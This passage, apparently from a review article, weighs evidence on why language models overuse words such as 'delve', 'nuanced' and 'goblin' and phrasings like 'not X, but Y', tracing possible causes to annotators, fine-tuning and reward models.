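The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest when they call it highly significant. Their main test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20 choices and each pair received about 135. They also fitted a model that allows for this, but tested its estimate of 52.4% against zero instead of 50%. The figures they report imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split and could plausibly be due to chance.

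The pattern across words also fits the hypothesis poorly. "Nuanced" had the largest increase in the released model, yet in pairs where the wordier version contained it, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time. They may have recognised it as an AI word, as with "delve" in the first experiment. If so, people recruited in 2025 are a poor guide to the preferences of the annotators who helped train earlier models.

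Even a reliable preference of 52% would leave much of the word overuse unexplained. Optimisation can enlarge a small preference, but the released Llama model had also been through supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward set fine-tuning aside because nobody had shown that it causes word overuse. Later studies of individual training stages found that fine-tuning can account for much of a model's sycophancy, so it is a serious rival explanation for word choice as well.

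### Did the annotators' English matter?

In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in *The Guardian* that ChatGPT had picked up the word "delve" from outsourced workers in Africa. Willison (2024) summarised the idea, writing that AI companies often send annotation work to countries such as Nigeria, where wages are low and many people have excellent English, and that formal Nigerian writing has a slightly different vocabulary.

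Hern thought that the workers had used the word in their example answers, whereas Juzek and Ward tested whether annotators prefer answers containing such words.

Neither idea is likely to explain much if "delve" isn't especially common in the annotators' English. Juzek and Ward found no sign that any national variety favours the 21 words, but most of their samples had only about a million words, in which "delve" might appear once or twice. Ugwuanyi's *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) used a much larger collection of online news. "Delve into" was most frequent in several Asian varieties, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and not in the Nigerian or Ghanaian ones.

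This is good reason to doubt the Nigerian version of the hypothesis, though it doesn't quite refute it. Hern's claim was about business English, which may differ from news, and the collection includes text published after ChatGPT's release, some of which may be AI-written. The Asian result could suggest another version of the hypothesis, since OpenAI has not said where ChatGPT's annotators lived.

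Juzek and Ward list other reasons why annotators might favour these words. Annotators tend to be young, and most of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Annotators in a hurry might also treat an impressive word as a sign of quality. The 2025 experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it had no comparison group of older people, people from other regions or people with more time.

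Evidence from other languages doesn't settle the matter either. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out that if companies tune their models mainly on English, the models' favourite words in other languages should be translations of the English ones. That would happen whether the preference for those words began with annotators' dialect or with their haste.

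### Phrases that are good once

By 2026 the best-known habit of AI writing was rejecting one idea to assert another, as in "it's not X, it's Y". Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted "rather than" in papers on language technology. The phrase was seven times as frequent in 2026 as in 2019, and more frequent still in papers that GPT models wrote from real titles and abstracts. Two of the researchers judged a sample of sentences without knowing the year, and found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying but about a tenth of those from 2026.

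The researchers also found that the preferred answers in public preference data tend to use the phrase more, and that open reward models score it higher. They conjecture that the format of the comparisons causes this. An annotator judging one answer may reasonably think that a contrast makes it clearer. Readers get annoyed when they meet the same device again and again, which a single comparison doesn't show. If the researchers are right, the model would acquire a bad habit even if annotators judged every pair sensibly. Hiring different annotators wouldn't help, but asking them to judge long texts or several answers together might.

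Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did, although the human sample contained only 38 examples. About half of the models' uses were correct but unnecessary. Three of five reward models usually scored "not X, but Y" above the same content written as "Y, not X", even where the contrast was unnecessary. Another had a weaker preference for "not X, but Y", and the fifth favoured "Y, not X".

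In open models, use of the construction rose after SFT and rose again after preference training. In two training datasets, preferred answers contained it more often than rejected ones. These findings fit the idea that preferences contribute. But 10 of the 12 open models used it less than people did, so the cause of the commercial models' overuse seems to be largely missing from the open ones. Peng and colleagues say that their evidence is observational and that only retraining with altered preference data could establish the cause.

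### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a developer tracing a model's habit to a reward. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, usually in metaphors. When the habit grew with GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that it was concentrated among people who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the assistant. That setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate per response under other settings.

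OpenAI then compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to score the answers with these words higher. This evidence is much more direct than the evidence on GPT-4o or "delve", because OpenAI identified a particular reward and showed that its scores favoured the words.

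The habit also spread beyond the setting in which it had been rewarded. During training, mentions of goblins rose by almost the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI found many examples in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, and GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. Reusing a model's answers as training examples can therefore carry a rewarded habit into the next model, a possibility that the stage-by-stage studies of sycophancy could not rule out.

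OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data at the same time, so even here the published evidence does not isolate the reward's effect. OpenAI also does not say whether the scores came from people's judgements or an AI judge. The goblins are good evidence that a small quirk in a reward can reach ordinary users through several rounds of training, but OpenAI's account does not link the quirk to annotators.
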